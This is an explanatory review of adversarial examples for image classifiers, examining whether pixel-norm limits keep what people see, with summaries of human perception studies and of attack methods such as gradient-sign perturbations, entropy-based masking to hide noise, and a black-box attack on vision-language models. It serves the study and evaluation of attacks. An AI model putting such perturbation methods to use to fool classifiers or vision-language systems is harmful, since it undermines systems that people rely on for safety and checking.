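# Whether adversarial perturbations preserve what an image shows

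## What does it mean for an altered image to keep its content?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has made or altered on purpose so that a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, labels it wrongly. In the best-known kind, the alteration is slight. For example, a photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to everyone, but the classifier labels it "gibbon". Researchers study these images partly for security, because classifiers help steer cars and check faces, and partly to learn how differently programs and people can treat the same picture. Both kinds of research depend on the claim that, to people, the altered picture still shows what it showed before.

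### Images, classifiers and the panda

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. In the Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a colour photograph stored as 800 × 600 × 3 whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns one class from a fixed list. For each class, the simplest version multiplies every number by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It returns the class with the highest total. In the slides' example, a grey picture of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2 scores −96.8 for "cat" and 437.9 for "dog", so the classifier chooses "dog" over "cat". A neural network chains many weighted sums like these, with non-linear steps in between.

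In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a network misclassify an image. They found this perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original, by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. The panda comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). Their method works out whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the network's error, then shifts every number by the same small amount ε in that direction.

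This works mostly because small changes add up across an image. If an image has n numbers and the weights have average size m, shifting every number by ε in the worst direction moves a class total by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.5, the total for a four-pixel greyscale image moves by 0.02. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, so the same shift moves its total by about 15.

In the panda's case, GoogLeNet's answer went from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture. The change to the picture was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* adds that this change is too small to alter the picture's 8-bit version, so nobody had to ask whether people still saw a panda.

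The panda is still the standard introduction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, opens with a panda and two pictures that look identical. But many attacks make much larger changes. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests an attack on models that process both images and text, changing pixel values by up to 16 or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. People who knew they were looking for alterations flagged 42% of the altered images at 16 and 27.4% at 8. For perturbations of this size, researchers can't justify not asking people by assuming that the original and altered images look identical.

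### How large is a perturbation?

Researchers mostly measure a perturbation with one of three distances, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define on pixel values rescaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ. (In a colour image, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs.)
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every difference, add the squares, take the root.
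- ℓ∞ is the largest single difference.

Suppose a greyscale 2 × 2 image has pixel values 0.2 and 0.9 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.0 in the bottom row, and we change it in two ways.

| | Two pixels change a lot | All four change a little |
|---|---|---|
| New values | 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.65, 0.35, 0.25 |
| Differences | +0.3, 0, 0, +0.4 | +0.25, −0.25, +0.25, +0.25 |
| ℓ0 | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ2 | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √(4 × 0.0625) = 0.5 |
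| ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The two changes are equally large by ℓ2, but ℓ0 and ℓ∞ rank them in opposite orders. A norm-bounded attack keeps its perturbation within a limit ε on one of these measures. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 would allow the change on the right and rule out the one on the left, while an ℓ0 limit of 2 would do the reverse. None of the three measures depends on what the picture shows, and a limit on any of them does not guarantee that people will still see the same thing.

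### The premise about people

Write f(x) for the class that the classifier returns for an image x, and O(x) for the human label, the class that people assign to it. O stands for "oracle", the usual name for an ideal version of that judgment. An altered image x′ is an error of the classifier, in the sense that matters here, when

f(x′) ≠ O(x′), with O(x′) = O(x).

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) starts from the first half of the formula as a broad definition, but notes that it is hard to work with because someone has to supply O. Most research therefore uses a substitute that doesn't involve people, requiring only that the prediction changes, f(x′) ≠ f(x), and that the perturbation stays within ε. This substitute assumes that the second half of the formula holds.

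Suppose a classifier reads a handwritten 3 correctly but outputs "5" for an altered version. If people still read a 3, the classifier has made a mistake. If they now read a 5, the classifier is right, and a test that only checks whether the prediction changed counts a correct answer as a successful attack. People may also see no digit at all. Tramèr and colleagues give their oracle a "garbage class" for such images, since there is no correct digit to compare the prediction with. The assumption that the content is preserved also fails when people see a new digit but the classifier still outputs the old one. Tramèr and colleagues call this an invariance adversarial example, and show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change.

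Some authors explicitly state the premise that an altered image keeps its content. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attack a program that looks for faint objects in CT scans of a plastic test body. They define h(x) as what a human observer would report about a scan x, and require h(x) = h(x′) for the altered scan x′. Their definition shows that "content" can mean more than a class label, since h includes both how confident the observer is that an object is present and where it is. An altered scan that leaves the object visible but appears to move it would therefore break the condition.

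Goodfellow (2018) complicates O in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* by arguing that human labels only approximate the truth, since people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions too. This matters more for the species of an animal in a photograph, which annotators can get wrong, than for the apparent gender of a face, which is by definition whatever people read from it. For apparent gender, there seems to be no truth beyond the human label.

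### Who has to show that the premise holds?

Goodfellow's lecture also explains why norm-bounded attacks became the standard. Scoring a classifier on altered images requires their correct labels, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. Copying the label from the nearby original is faster and cheaper. Goodfellow says the limit ε is there to ensure that the copied label is still correct, and he calls it a common misconception that its purpose is to keep the perturbation invisible. In his view, researchers should set ε as high as they can without changing the image's class, so that they test the classifier on as many images as possible.

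The copied label is therefore only as reliable as the choice of ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, which is a quarter of the range from black to white at every pixel. They argued in a footnote that each pixel in these images roughly records "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope with shifts of that size, and they reported that people read the altered digits "without difficulty". This argument and the researchers' observation may well be right at 0.25, but they don't justify larger shifts or the same shift in other kinds of picture.

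Unrestricted attacks have no limit on pixel distance. They may recolour an image or generate a new one, and without a close original to copy a label from, someone has to judge what the image shows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that was unmistakably a bird or a bicycle, and human judges checked every submission. If even one judge found the image ambiguous, the attack did not count, regardless of how the classifier labelled it.

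Papers differ on how many people must agree on an image's label. Brown and colleagues require unanimity, Tramèr and colleagues set the threshold at 70%, and *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses the majority vote of five paid workers. If three of five workers call a smudged digit a 3, it is a 3 by majority vote but has no valid label under the other two rules. This matters when comparing success rates between papers.

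### Four things an altered image can keep

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attacks by what the attacker must preserve. In one category, the altered image must be indistinguishable from the original. In another, it must still clearly show the same person, and in a third, it can show any cat. Adapting these categories slightly gives four properties that are easy to confuse.

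**Imperceptibility** means that people cannot tell that anyone has altered the image. In the strict form, people compare the altered image with the original. If they cannot tell the two apart, they will see the same content in both, including the class. In the loose form, people see only the altered image and judge whether it looks untouched. An image that passes this looser test may still have changed class. For example, changing 20 pixels could turn a 3 into a tidy 5 that might pass as an ordinary 5.

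**Class preservation** means that the human label stays the same. The digits at ε = 0.25 keep their labels even though a shift of that size on every pixel is easy to see. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) alters pictures of exercises so that AI systems answer them wrongly and students cannot use those systems to cheat. The altered pictures scored 0.580 on SSIM, an index of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. Annotators who compared each one with its original found the same answerable content in 97.8% of their decisive judgments, which exclude the pairs they marked "unsure". The content of a question is richer than a class label, but an image can likewise keep it through a visible change.

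**Attribute preservation** concerns everything else that people can read from the picture, such as hair colour or identity. If a classifier sorts faces by apparent gender, an attack that only recolours the hair can preserve the class but change an attribute. Gilmer and colleagues describe a case where the change is visible but preserves the attributes. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match crops the picture or adds a border to get past a copyright filter. Viewers notice the change but don't mind, because they still see the same fight between the same boxers.

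**Realism** means that the image looks like a picture of something real, whether or not it resembles any original. Gilmer and colleagues imagine people banned from a building who wear disguises to get past a face-recognition camera while guards watch the door. The disguised face has to look like a real face but not like the wearer's own, so the image can be realistic without preserving identity. An alteration can also be imperceptible in an image that isn't realistic, as when an altered frame from a crudely drawn video game fits in perfectly among the other frames.

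### Two definitions of an unrestricted adversarial example

Song and colleagues, and later Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues in *SCOOTER* (2025), formally define an unrestricted adversarial example, and their definitions include different properties from the four above.

Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks realistic to people and for which f(x′) ≠ O(x′). The definition deliberately makes no reference to an original image. Their motivating case is an attacker who replaces a stop sign with a new one, in a different font or a smaller size, that drivers recognise and a classifier does not. Their definition of a norm-bounded adversarial example does refer to an original, and it explicitly requires O(x′) = O(x), which Tramèr and colleagues leave as a background assumption. Every norm-bounded example in this sense also fits the unrestricted definition.

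In practice, Song and colleagues use a stricter test than their definition of an adversarial example requires. They ask a generator for an image of a given class, say a 3, and count a success only if people agree that it is a 3. If people see an 8 and the classifier labels it a 5, the image meets the definition, because people and the classifier disagree, but Song and colleagues would count it as a failure. When an image has no original, preserving its class means matching the intended class instead of an original label.

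SCOOTER is a framework for testing whether online participants notice unrestricted attacks. Fazlija and colleagues start with an original image that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier predicts correctly. An attack therefore can't count as a success because the classifier already got the image wrong, or because the prediction moved from one valid label to another in a picture with two objects. The altered image must then meet three conditions.

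1. The label that people most often give it is the same as the one they most often give the original.
2. The classifier's prediction differs from that label.
3. People's average rating of how real the altered images look lies within a tolerance Δ of the average for unaltered images. In their studies the scale runs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and Δ is 0.2.

An image can meet the first condition even when most people no longer give it the original label. If 95 people in 100 call the original a lizard, and 40 call the altered version a lizard, 30 a leaf and 30 a frog, the most common label has not changed and the image passes. The third condition compares averages over sets of images, so it describes an attack's output as a whole better than any single picture, and a set can pass even if it includes a few crude fakes among many good ones.

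The replacement stop sign meets Song and colleagues' definition but not SCOOTER's, which excludes images made without a reference image because its conditions require a comparison. SCOOTER also tests for imperceptibility, which Song and colleagues do not require. It uses the loose form of imperceptibility and distinguishes it from photorealism, so an altered copy of a grainy old photograph should look like the other grainy old photographs in the collection. Neither definition requires an image to keep its attributes. An attack that turned every brown-haired face blonde could satisfy both if the results looked natural and people still gave them the same class.

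### The picture collections

Most of the evidence comes from five public datasets.

- MNIST: handwritten digits from 0 to 9, in grey, 28 × 28 pixels.
- SVHN: digits from house numbers in Google Street View, in colour, 32 × 32 pixels, with 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing, by the count in MLDatasets' *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*.
- CelebA: photographs of faces, which Song and colleagues group into female and male.
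- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and planes, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it.
- ImageNet: larger photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them particular species.

The choice of dataset affects how far one can trust the human label. Song and colleagues picked three datasets labelled by digit or gender because paid workers find these easier and less ambiguous to label than the classes of CIFAR-10. ImageNet is harder still. Goodfellow points out that people are not very good at recognizing its obscure classes, such as the dhole, a wild dog. An annotator who cannot identify a dhole in the original photograph cannot judge whether the altered one still shows it.

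## Does a small pixel difference mean that people see the same thing?

Researchers rely on the limit ε to keep the copied label valid, but it can exclude altered images that look the same as the original or admit ones that look different. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes these failures in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. The condition is D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D(x, x′) is the distance between an original image x and an altered image x′. It is *necessary* for looking the same if every altered image that looks the same as the original meets it, and *sufficient* if every altered image that meets it looks the same.

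If two images can look the same to people despite a large pixel difference, a defence built around small differences doesn't cover some attacks that people would also miss. If a small difference can change what people see, a classifier trained to give the same answer for every image within a pixel distance ε of the original may learn answers that people would call wrong.

### Pictures that look alike but lie far apart

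Suppose an image shows a 1 as a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right changes 20 pixels from white to black and another 20 from black to white, so ℓ0 is 40, ℓ2 is √40 ≈ 6.3, and ℓ∞ is 1, the largest value it can take. The image still shows a 1. But the shift is larger in both ℓ0 and ℓ2 than the change that turned a 3 into a 5 in the previous section, which changed only 20 pixels and so had an ℓ2 distance of at most 4.5.

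A change of lighting can also produce a large ℓ2 distance without changing what an image shows. Adding 0.11 to every number in a 32 × 32 colour image makes the scene only slightly brighter, but the ℓ2 distance is 0.11 × √3,072 ≈ 6.1, which is more than some attackers need to make people misread a photograph.

Sharif and colleagues give two examples, small photographs of a dog and a horse that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. People still see a dog and a horse, but a neural network labelled them "cat" and "truck". Each altered photograph differs from its original in at least 3,010 of its 3,072 pixel values, with an ℓ2 distance of at least 15.83 (the maximum is 55.43) and an ℓ∞ distance of at least 0.87. These distances are far larger than those in commonly used norm-bounded attacks, and defences designed for small pixel distances fail against such shifts and rotations.

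### Different pictures that lie close together

A limit on pixel changes can be loose enough to let an attacker erase what an image shows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns a cat and a truck into the same grey rectangle. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use this to check other people's results. A classifier gives the same answer for every grey rectangle, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. If a paper reports higher accuracy than that at ε = 0.5, its attack was faulty.

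Perturbations well below 0.5 can change what people see, and how large they must be depends on the kind of picture. An attacker with limit ε can darken one pixel and brighten its darker neighbour, which reduces the difference between them by up to 2ε. In handwritten digits, ink and background differ by almost the whole scale, so an ε of 0.3 still leaves a contrast of about 0.4. Carlini and colleagues say that people can often read digits at that level. Photographs have less contrast. A grey cat on a grey sofa may differ from it by only 0.2 along much of its outline. Carlini and colleagues report that noise with an ℓ∞ size of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images "completely unrecognizable".

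Even unaltered pictures of different things can be close together. Goodfellow searched MNIST for the nearest pairs of digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. One pair, a 7 and a 9, is 3.21 apart in ℓ2, about half the distance between our stroke and its shifted copy. He found that ℓ0, ℓ1 (the sum of all the differences) and ℓ2 each place some digits of another class closer to an example digit than noisy copies of that digit. ℓ∞ does better here. The 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart by that measure, so a change limited to 0.3 cannot turn one into the other. But he adds that uniform noise is an example that favors ℓ∞, and that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better on others.

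### What people read within the usual limits

A grey rectangle is an extreme case, and nobody had proposed 0.5 as a limit. Sharif and colleagues tested whether people could misread images at distances that researchers did use. They ran three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 participants in the United States. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten classes, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

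Every study had three groups. The first saw unaltered images, the second saw versions altered to fool only a classifier, and the third saw versions altered to fool both the classifier and people. The two kinds of altered images were about equally far from the originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same image, so participants could not use their memory of the original to judge an altered one.

The ℓ0 study used 75 handwritten digits. An automated attack made the second group's images, changing 4.9% of the pixels on average. For the third group, a member of the team edited the digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the classifier's output, and changed 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 out of 784. The other two studies used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs each, one at an ℓ2 distance of 6 and the other at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. In these studies, a program made both altered sets, steering the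 second group's images towards high structural similarity with the originals (SSIM, the index from the previous section) and the third group's towards low similarity.

| Study | Unaltered | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, digits, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 = 6, photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.1, photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

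At the same pixel distance, people's answers could match the digits' original labels 97% or 3% of the time on average, depending on which pixels changed.

The three results in the right-hand column have different meanings. Random guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time, so 3% means that people were reading a different digit. They were also confident, with an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, compared with at most 4.47 in the other groups. By majority vote, none of the 75 digits kept its label. With the photographs, confidence dropped to about 3, which looks more like confusion than like seeing a new object. Participants had to pick one of the ten classes, so the study can't distinguish those who saw a truck from those who saw a smear and guessed.

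In the middle column, accuracy fell from 91% to 79% at ℓ∞ = 0.1, even though the program was meant to keep the altered photographs similar to the originals.

Sharif and colleagues stress that they have not shown earlier attacks to be visible, only that the limits allow images that people misread. Most attackers have no reason to look for such images. The researchers also accept that lower limits might be sufficient. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, roughly three times the 8 steps that Carlini and colleagues use as their example for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The finding matters more for defences than for attacks in the literature, because a defence that guarantees a constant answer within ε must give that answer for every image within ε, including those that a person edited by hand.

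### When do people first notice a change?

Those studies measured what class people saw. People usually notice a change to an image long before it makes a cat stop looking like a cat. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) set out to measure the point at which people first notice a change, which psychologists call the just-noticeable difference.

Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat at 299 × 299 pixels. Each press of the right arrow key made a hidden change one step stronger, and the left arrow undid it. They submitted the picture as soon as it looked just noticeably different from the original. Each photograph had ten kinds of change, two of which followed the noise patterns of standard attacks. The researchers designed the other eight, which pushed selected pixel values towards the middle of the scale. The selections included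 a single value, 288 values in scattered dots, 288 around the animal's eyes, a small patch, a large patch and the whole picture. Four extra trials had a sudden, obvious change at step 20 to catch people who were clicking through. The analysis uses only the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four.

People noticed different kinds of change at different distances, which wouldn't happen if the distance matched human perception. With the macaw, they noticed the noise of one attack at a median ℓ2 distance of 1,049 (on the 0-to-255 scale), but noticed a loss of contrast across the whole picture only at 4,402.

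Perhaps ℓ2 is simply the wrong norm. ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ belong to a family, the *p*-norms: raise each difference to the power p, add them up and take the p-th root. As p grows, the result approaches ℓ∞. Sen and colleagues found a way to test the whole family at once. If a perturbation changes s numbers by a steps each, its p-norm is

a × s^(1/p).

Two perturbations that change equally many numbers therefore have the same p-norm exactly when they use the same number of steps, whatever p is. With the cat, people noticed 288 scattered red dots at a median of 62 steps and 288 changes around the eyes at a median of 37, so no choice of p makes the norms at those two medians equal. This is because people look at eyes, while a p-norm adds up the sizes of the changes regardless of where they are.

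They also compared three measures from outside the family. Earth mover's distance is the least total shifting needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's. The remaining two were SSIM and the distance between the internal outputs of a neural network. None fitted. On the average over all trials, the best approximation was the pixel 3-norm, and two of the cat's perturbations give a feel for why. People noticed a small patch (288 numbers) at a median of 35 steps and a large one (30,603 numbers) at 12. Putting these into the formula gives:

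| Norm | Small patch | Large patch | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
| p = 2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| p = 3 | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| p = ∞ | 35 | 12 | 2.9 |

A larger area makes a faint change only somewhat easier to see. The 1-norm and 2-norm give area too much weight, the ∞-norm gives it none, and the 3-norm falls in between. But the 3-norm doesn't account for the difference between eyes and dots, where the ratio is 62/37 ≈ 1.7 for every p. It doesn't account for colour either. On the panda, people noticed scattered changes to all three colours at 31 steps, and equally many changes to red alone at 57.5 steps.

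The mismatch is much larger across all ten kinds of change. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the work, divides the largest just-noticeable distance by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1. The 3-norm scores 11.2 for the cat, 11.9 for the macaw and 17.8 for the panda, where the ∞-norm is slightly better at 14. The 2-norm scores between 90 and 143. These ratios are probably too low, since they cover only ten kinds of change and leave out the trials in which participants gave up, as they did about half the time when a single number was changing.

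The same paper shows that one limit can be too strict for some changes and too loose for others. A defender who uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8 steps would ignore larger changes to the small patch on the cat, though people don't notice the patch until it has changed by 35 steps. The classifier calls the cat a lynx from 20 steps onwards, so the attacker has a wide range of unnoticed attacks outside the limit. On the panda, people notice the noise from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's attack at 4 steps, so much of what the limit allows is visible. Raising the limit would allow more visible noise, and lowering it would exclude more changes that people don't notice.

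The study used only three photographs, and participants could flick back to the original at any time, which a guard looking at a single picture cannot do, so the absolute thresholds may well be different in practice. But testing more photographs would probably not show that the norms track what people see, because one clear mismatch is enough to show that a measure doesn't.

### Why noise hides in busy regions

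Part of the mismatch between pixel differences and what people see comes from visual masking, in which a busy pattern makes another pattern on top of it harder to see. Faint speckle that stands out in a clear sky disappears in gravel, even though its pixel norm is the same in both.

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, turned masking into an attack. They started from a standard method that shifts all the pixels a little, over and over, until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer with the desired confidence. In one of their examples this makes an umbrella a "slug" with more than 99% confidence, but leaves visible patterns in the smooth parts of the picture. Their version first measures how busy each region is by its entropy,

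S = −Σ p log p,

where each p is the share of nearby pixels with a given shade of grey. In a patch of even sky, one shade has a share of 1 and S is 0. If eight shades are equally common, S is 3 (with logarithms to base 2). The attack then changes only pixels in regions where S is above a threshold.

Fewer pixels must produce the same effect, so each must change more. In a demonstration with random masks, an attack needed 14 rounds when the mask let through 43% of the full strength and 86 rounds when it let through 4%. Hiding an attack in this way can therefore increase its ℓ∞ size while making it harder to see.

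The researchers showed 35 participants 240 pairs of ImageNet pictures. A third of the pairs showed an original beside itself, a third showed an original beside a version altered by the standard attack, and a third showed an original beside a version altered by the hidden attack. Each pair stayed on the screen for five seconds, and participants clicked "Identical" or "Different". On average, they called the pairs with the standard attack identical less than half the time and those with the hidden attack identical more than half the time, a very large difference by conventional standards (Cohen's d ≈ 2.29).

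The results of Göpfert and colleagues suggest that masking hides much of the noise, but not all of it, from people who have five seconds and the original next to the attacked image. Participants almost always recognised identical pairs, but they called the hidden attacks identical significantly less often, as the researchers' own fifth test showed. Some artefacts also remained around sharp edges. The researchers' conclusion that people do not perceive the hidden attacks as different from the originals is therefore too strong.

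### Could a better distance solve the problem?

One way to improve a distance is to weight pixels by how busy their surroundings are. Tramèr and colleagues present an argument about how much it would take for such corrections to produce a formula that tracks what people see, at least for class labels.

They call a distance *aligned* with the human label O if it always puts images of the same class closer than images of other classes. More exactly, take any image x, any x₁ with the same label and any x₂ with a different one. The distance is aligned if

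dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

in every such case. If it fails even once, there is a *distance-oracle misalignment*.

ℓ2 fails easily. Tramèr and colleagues take an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and replace the bird with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. They then add random noise of exactly the same size to the original, and the goldfinch looks untouched. A hermit crab and a strawberry give the same result at 22. Some arithmetic shows how this is possible. Spread evenly over a 299 × 299 colour image, an ℓ2 distance of 19 is about 9 steps out of 255 per number. Gathered in one place, with changes of 0.3 per number, it covers a square of about 37 × 37 pixels, enough for a small bird. The same will happen in any collection of photographs with small objects in them.

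Misalignment means that for some images no ε is right. Suppose the smallest perturbation that changes the class of x has size ε\*, and some harmless alteration of x is larger than ε\*. If a classifier is robust only to perturbations smaller than ε\*, the harmless alteration may still fool it. If it is also robust to perturbations of size ε\*, it must give the old label to an image that now shows something else.

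Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that agrees with people on every image. Their proof uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest stored example.

1. Suppose someone hands us an aligned distance. Store one labelled example of each class, so ten pictures for the ten digits.
2. Take a new image x, whose human label is, say, 3. One stored example shares that label, and the other nine do not.
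3. Because the distance is aligned, x is closer to the stored 3 than to any of the other nine.
4. The nearest stored example is therefore always the right one, and the classifier never makes a mistake.

Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned, though not very informative, distance between two images, which is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Anyone who can find an aligned distance can therefore build a perfect classifier, and vice versa, but a perfect classifier would have no adversarial examples to measure.

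The lemma applies only to a distance that gets every comparison right, which amounts to a necessary and sufficient condition for keeping the class. An approximate distance might still be useful, and SSIM and distances learned from human judgments are attempts at one. The lemma also doesn't rule out a limit that is sufficient but not necessary. For that, ε only has to stay below ε\* for the images in the test, however many harmless alterations lie outside the limit.

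### The case for norms

The best defence of norms rests on this weaker requirement. Carlini and colleagues agree that a limit on pixel distance is a poor model of real attackers, but it has the advantage of being exactly defined. Two laboratories that test the same classifier at the same ε are testing the same claim, and either can prove the other wrong. Human judgments, by contrast, vary with the viewing time, the screen and whether the original is in sight. Carlini and colleagues also argue that a classifier that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions, so a norm-bounded test can expose a weak classifier even though passing it proves little.

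*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) also argues that small norms are neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity, and it describes a search for attacks guided by human preferences. The search converges after a few rounds, but each search needs a person, which would be hard to arrange for a test set of 10,000 images.

Researchers rarely give reasons like these. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception well.

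At small ε, limiting the norm probably preserves class labels much more reliably than it keeps people from noticing the change. People spotted the noise on the panda at 4 steps, but it is hard to imagine anyone calling it a gibbon at 8. Goodfellow defends a limit of that size as a way to keep the label, which makes much more sense than treating it as a guarantee that nobody will see the change.

Even so, keeping pixel changes small doesn't guarantee that people will still see the original label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a classifier that got 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images right under a standard set of norm-bounded attacks, a record at the time. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that the classifier got wrong. Those images come from the hardest quarter or so of the test set, so they don't show that most altered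 images lose their label. But a classifier can now be accurate enough that some of its remaining "errors" are on images with no clear right answer.

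## How can one test whether people notice the alteration?

Pixel distances are a poor guide to what people notice, so anyone who claims that an alteration is invisible has to show the images to people. The results depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2019 study, crowd workers who compared recoloured photographs with real ones judged the recoloured one more realistic almost half the time. When Fazlija and colleagues tested the same attack with SCOOTER, participants rated its images close to "definitely modified". The two studies differed in the tasks they gave people and in the classifiers the attack had to fool.

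### What guessing looks like in each design

The simplest test is to show people two images, one altered and one not, and ask which is altered. People who can't see the alteration have to guess, so they are right 50% of the time. How suspicious they are doesn't affect their score, because they must pick exactly one image from each pair. If the unaltered image is the original of the altered one, this tests the strict form of imperceptibility.

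Other researchers ask which of the two images looks more realistic. Guessing again gives 50%, but people can now score 50% without guessing. Suppose an attack turns a red umbrella blue. Everyone can see the difference, but umbrellas come in both colours, so half of the participants choose the blue one. Two identical pictures would get the same score. A preference test therefore measures realism rather than whether people notice the alteration, and an alteration that makes a picture more attractive could score above 50%.

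Single-image tests fit the loose form of imperceptibility. Participants say whether each image is altered, or rate how real it looks. These tests have no fixed chance level, because a suspicious person might flag 60% of all images and a trusting one 5% without either of them seeing any alteration. The right baseline is therefore how often the same people flag unaltered images.

| Task | Result if nobody can see the alteration | What it measures |
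|---|---|---|
| Pick the altered image of a pair | Right 50% of the time | Whether people can find the alteration with a second image to compare |
| Choose the more realistic of two | Altered image chosen 50% of the time | Whether the altered image looks less real than the other |
| Call a single image altered or unaltered | Both kinds flagged equally often | Whether people suspect the image on its own |
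| Rate a single image for realness | Same average for both kinds | The same, by degree |

How often people flag unaltered images can reverse the reading of a result. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that, at 16 steps, people flagged 42% of the altered images and only 2% of the unaltered ones. The paper concludes that the other 58% of the altered images "pass the human check". But people saw 25 images of each kind, so when they flagged an image, they were right about 95% of the time (42 ÷ 44). At 8 steps, they flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the unaltered ones, so they were right about 80% of the time (27.4 ÷ 34.3).

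We can also estimate how these people would have done in a paired test. Suppose they really saw the alteration in 41% of the images changed by 16 steps and had to guess on the rest. They would get those 41% right and half of the remaining 59%, or about 70% in total. Few people would call an attack imperceptible if participants could pick out the altered image 70% of the time.

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) asked eight people whether single images were original or modified, and treated 50% as chance. Participants judged unaltered images to be original 91.5% of the time, but images from DiffAttack, which makes its changes inside an image-generating program, only 57% of the time. They therefore flagged the DiffAttack images about five times as often as the unaltered ones (43% against 8.5%), even though 57% looks good for the attack when compared with 50%.

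Quan (2020), in *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks*, used unaltered images as a baseline, which is the right comparison, but collected few judgments of them. The study took 20 photographs and made 800 altered versions with four attack methods, stopping each method at various stages. Each of 165 crowd workers judged 24 or 25 images, one at a time, and every image received five judgments. Workers flagged images from the late stages of one method about as often as the unaltered ones, and Quan concluded that they could hardly tell the two apart. However, the unaltered images received only 100 judgments in total, so the margin of error is up to about ten percentage points. At least 65 of the workers never saw an unaltered image, so the baseline comes largely from different people.

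Requiring participants to pick a fixed number of images causes a different problem. In a second test in *Pushing the Frontier*, the researchers told ten participants that exactly half of 40 images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. All 40 were altered, ten by each of four attacks. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and 30% and 32% from the last two. These figures have to average 50% because everyone picks 20 of the 40 images, and an attack's figure falls if a cruder attack is added to the test. The test can therefore rank attacks by how noticeable they are, but it can't show that people fail to notice any of them.

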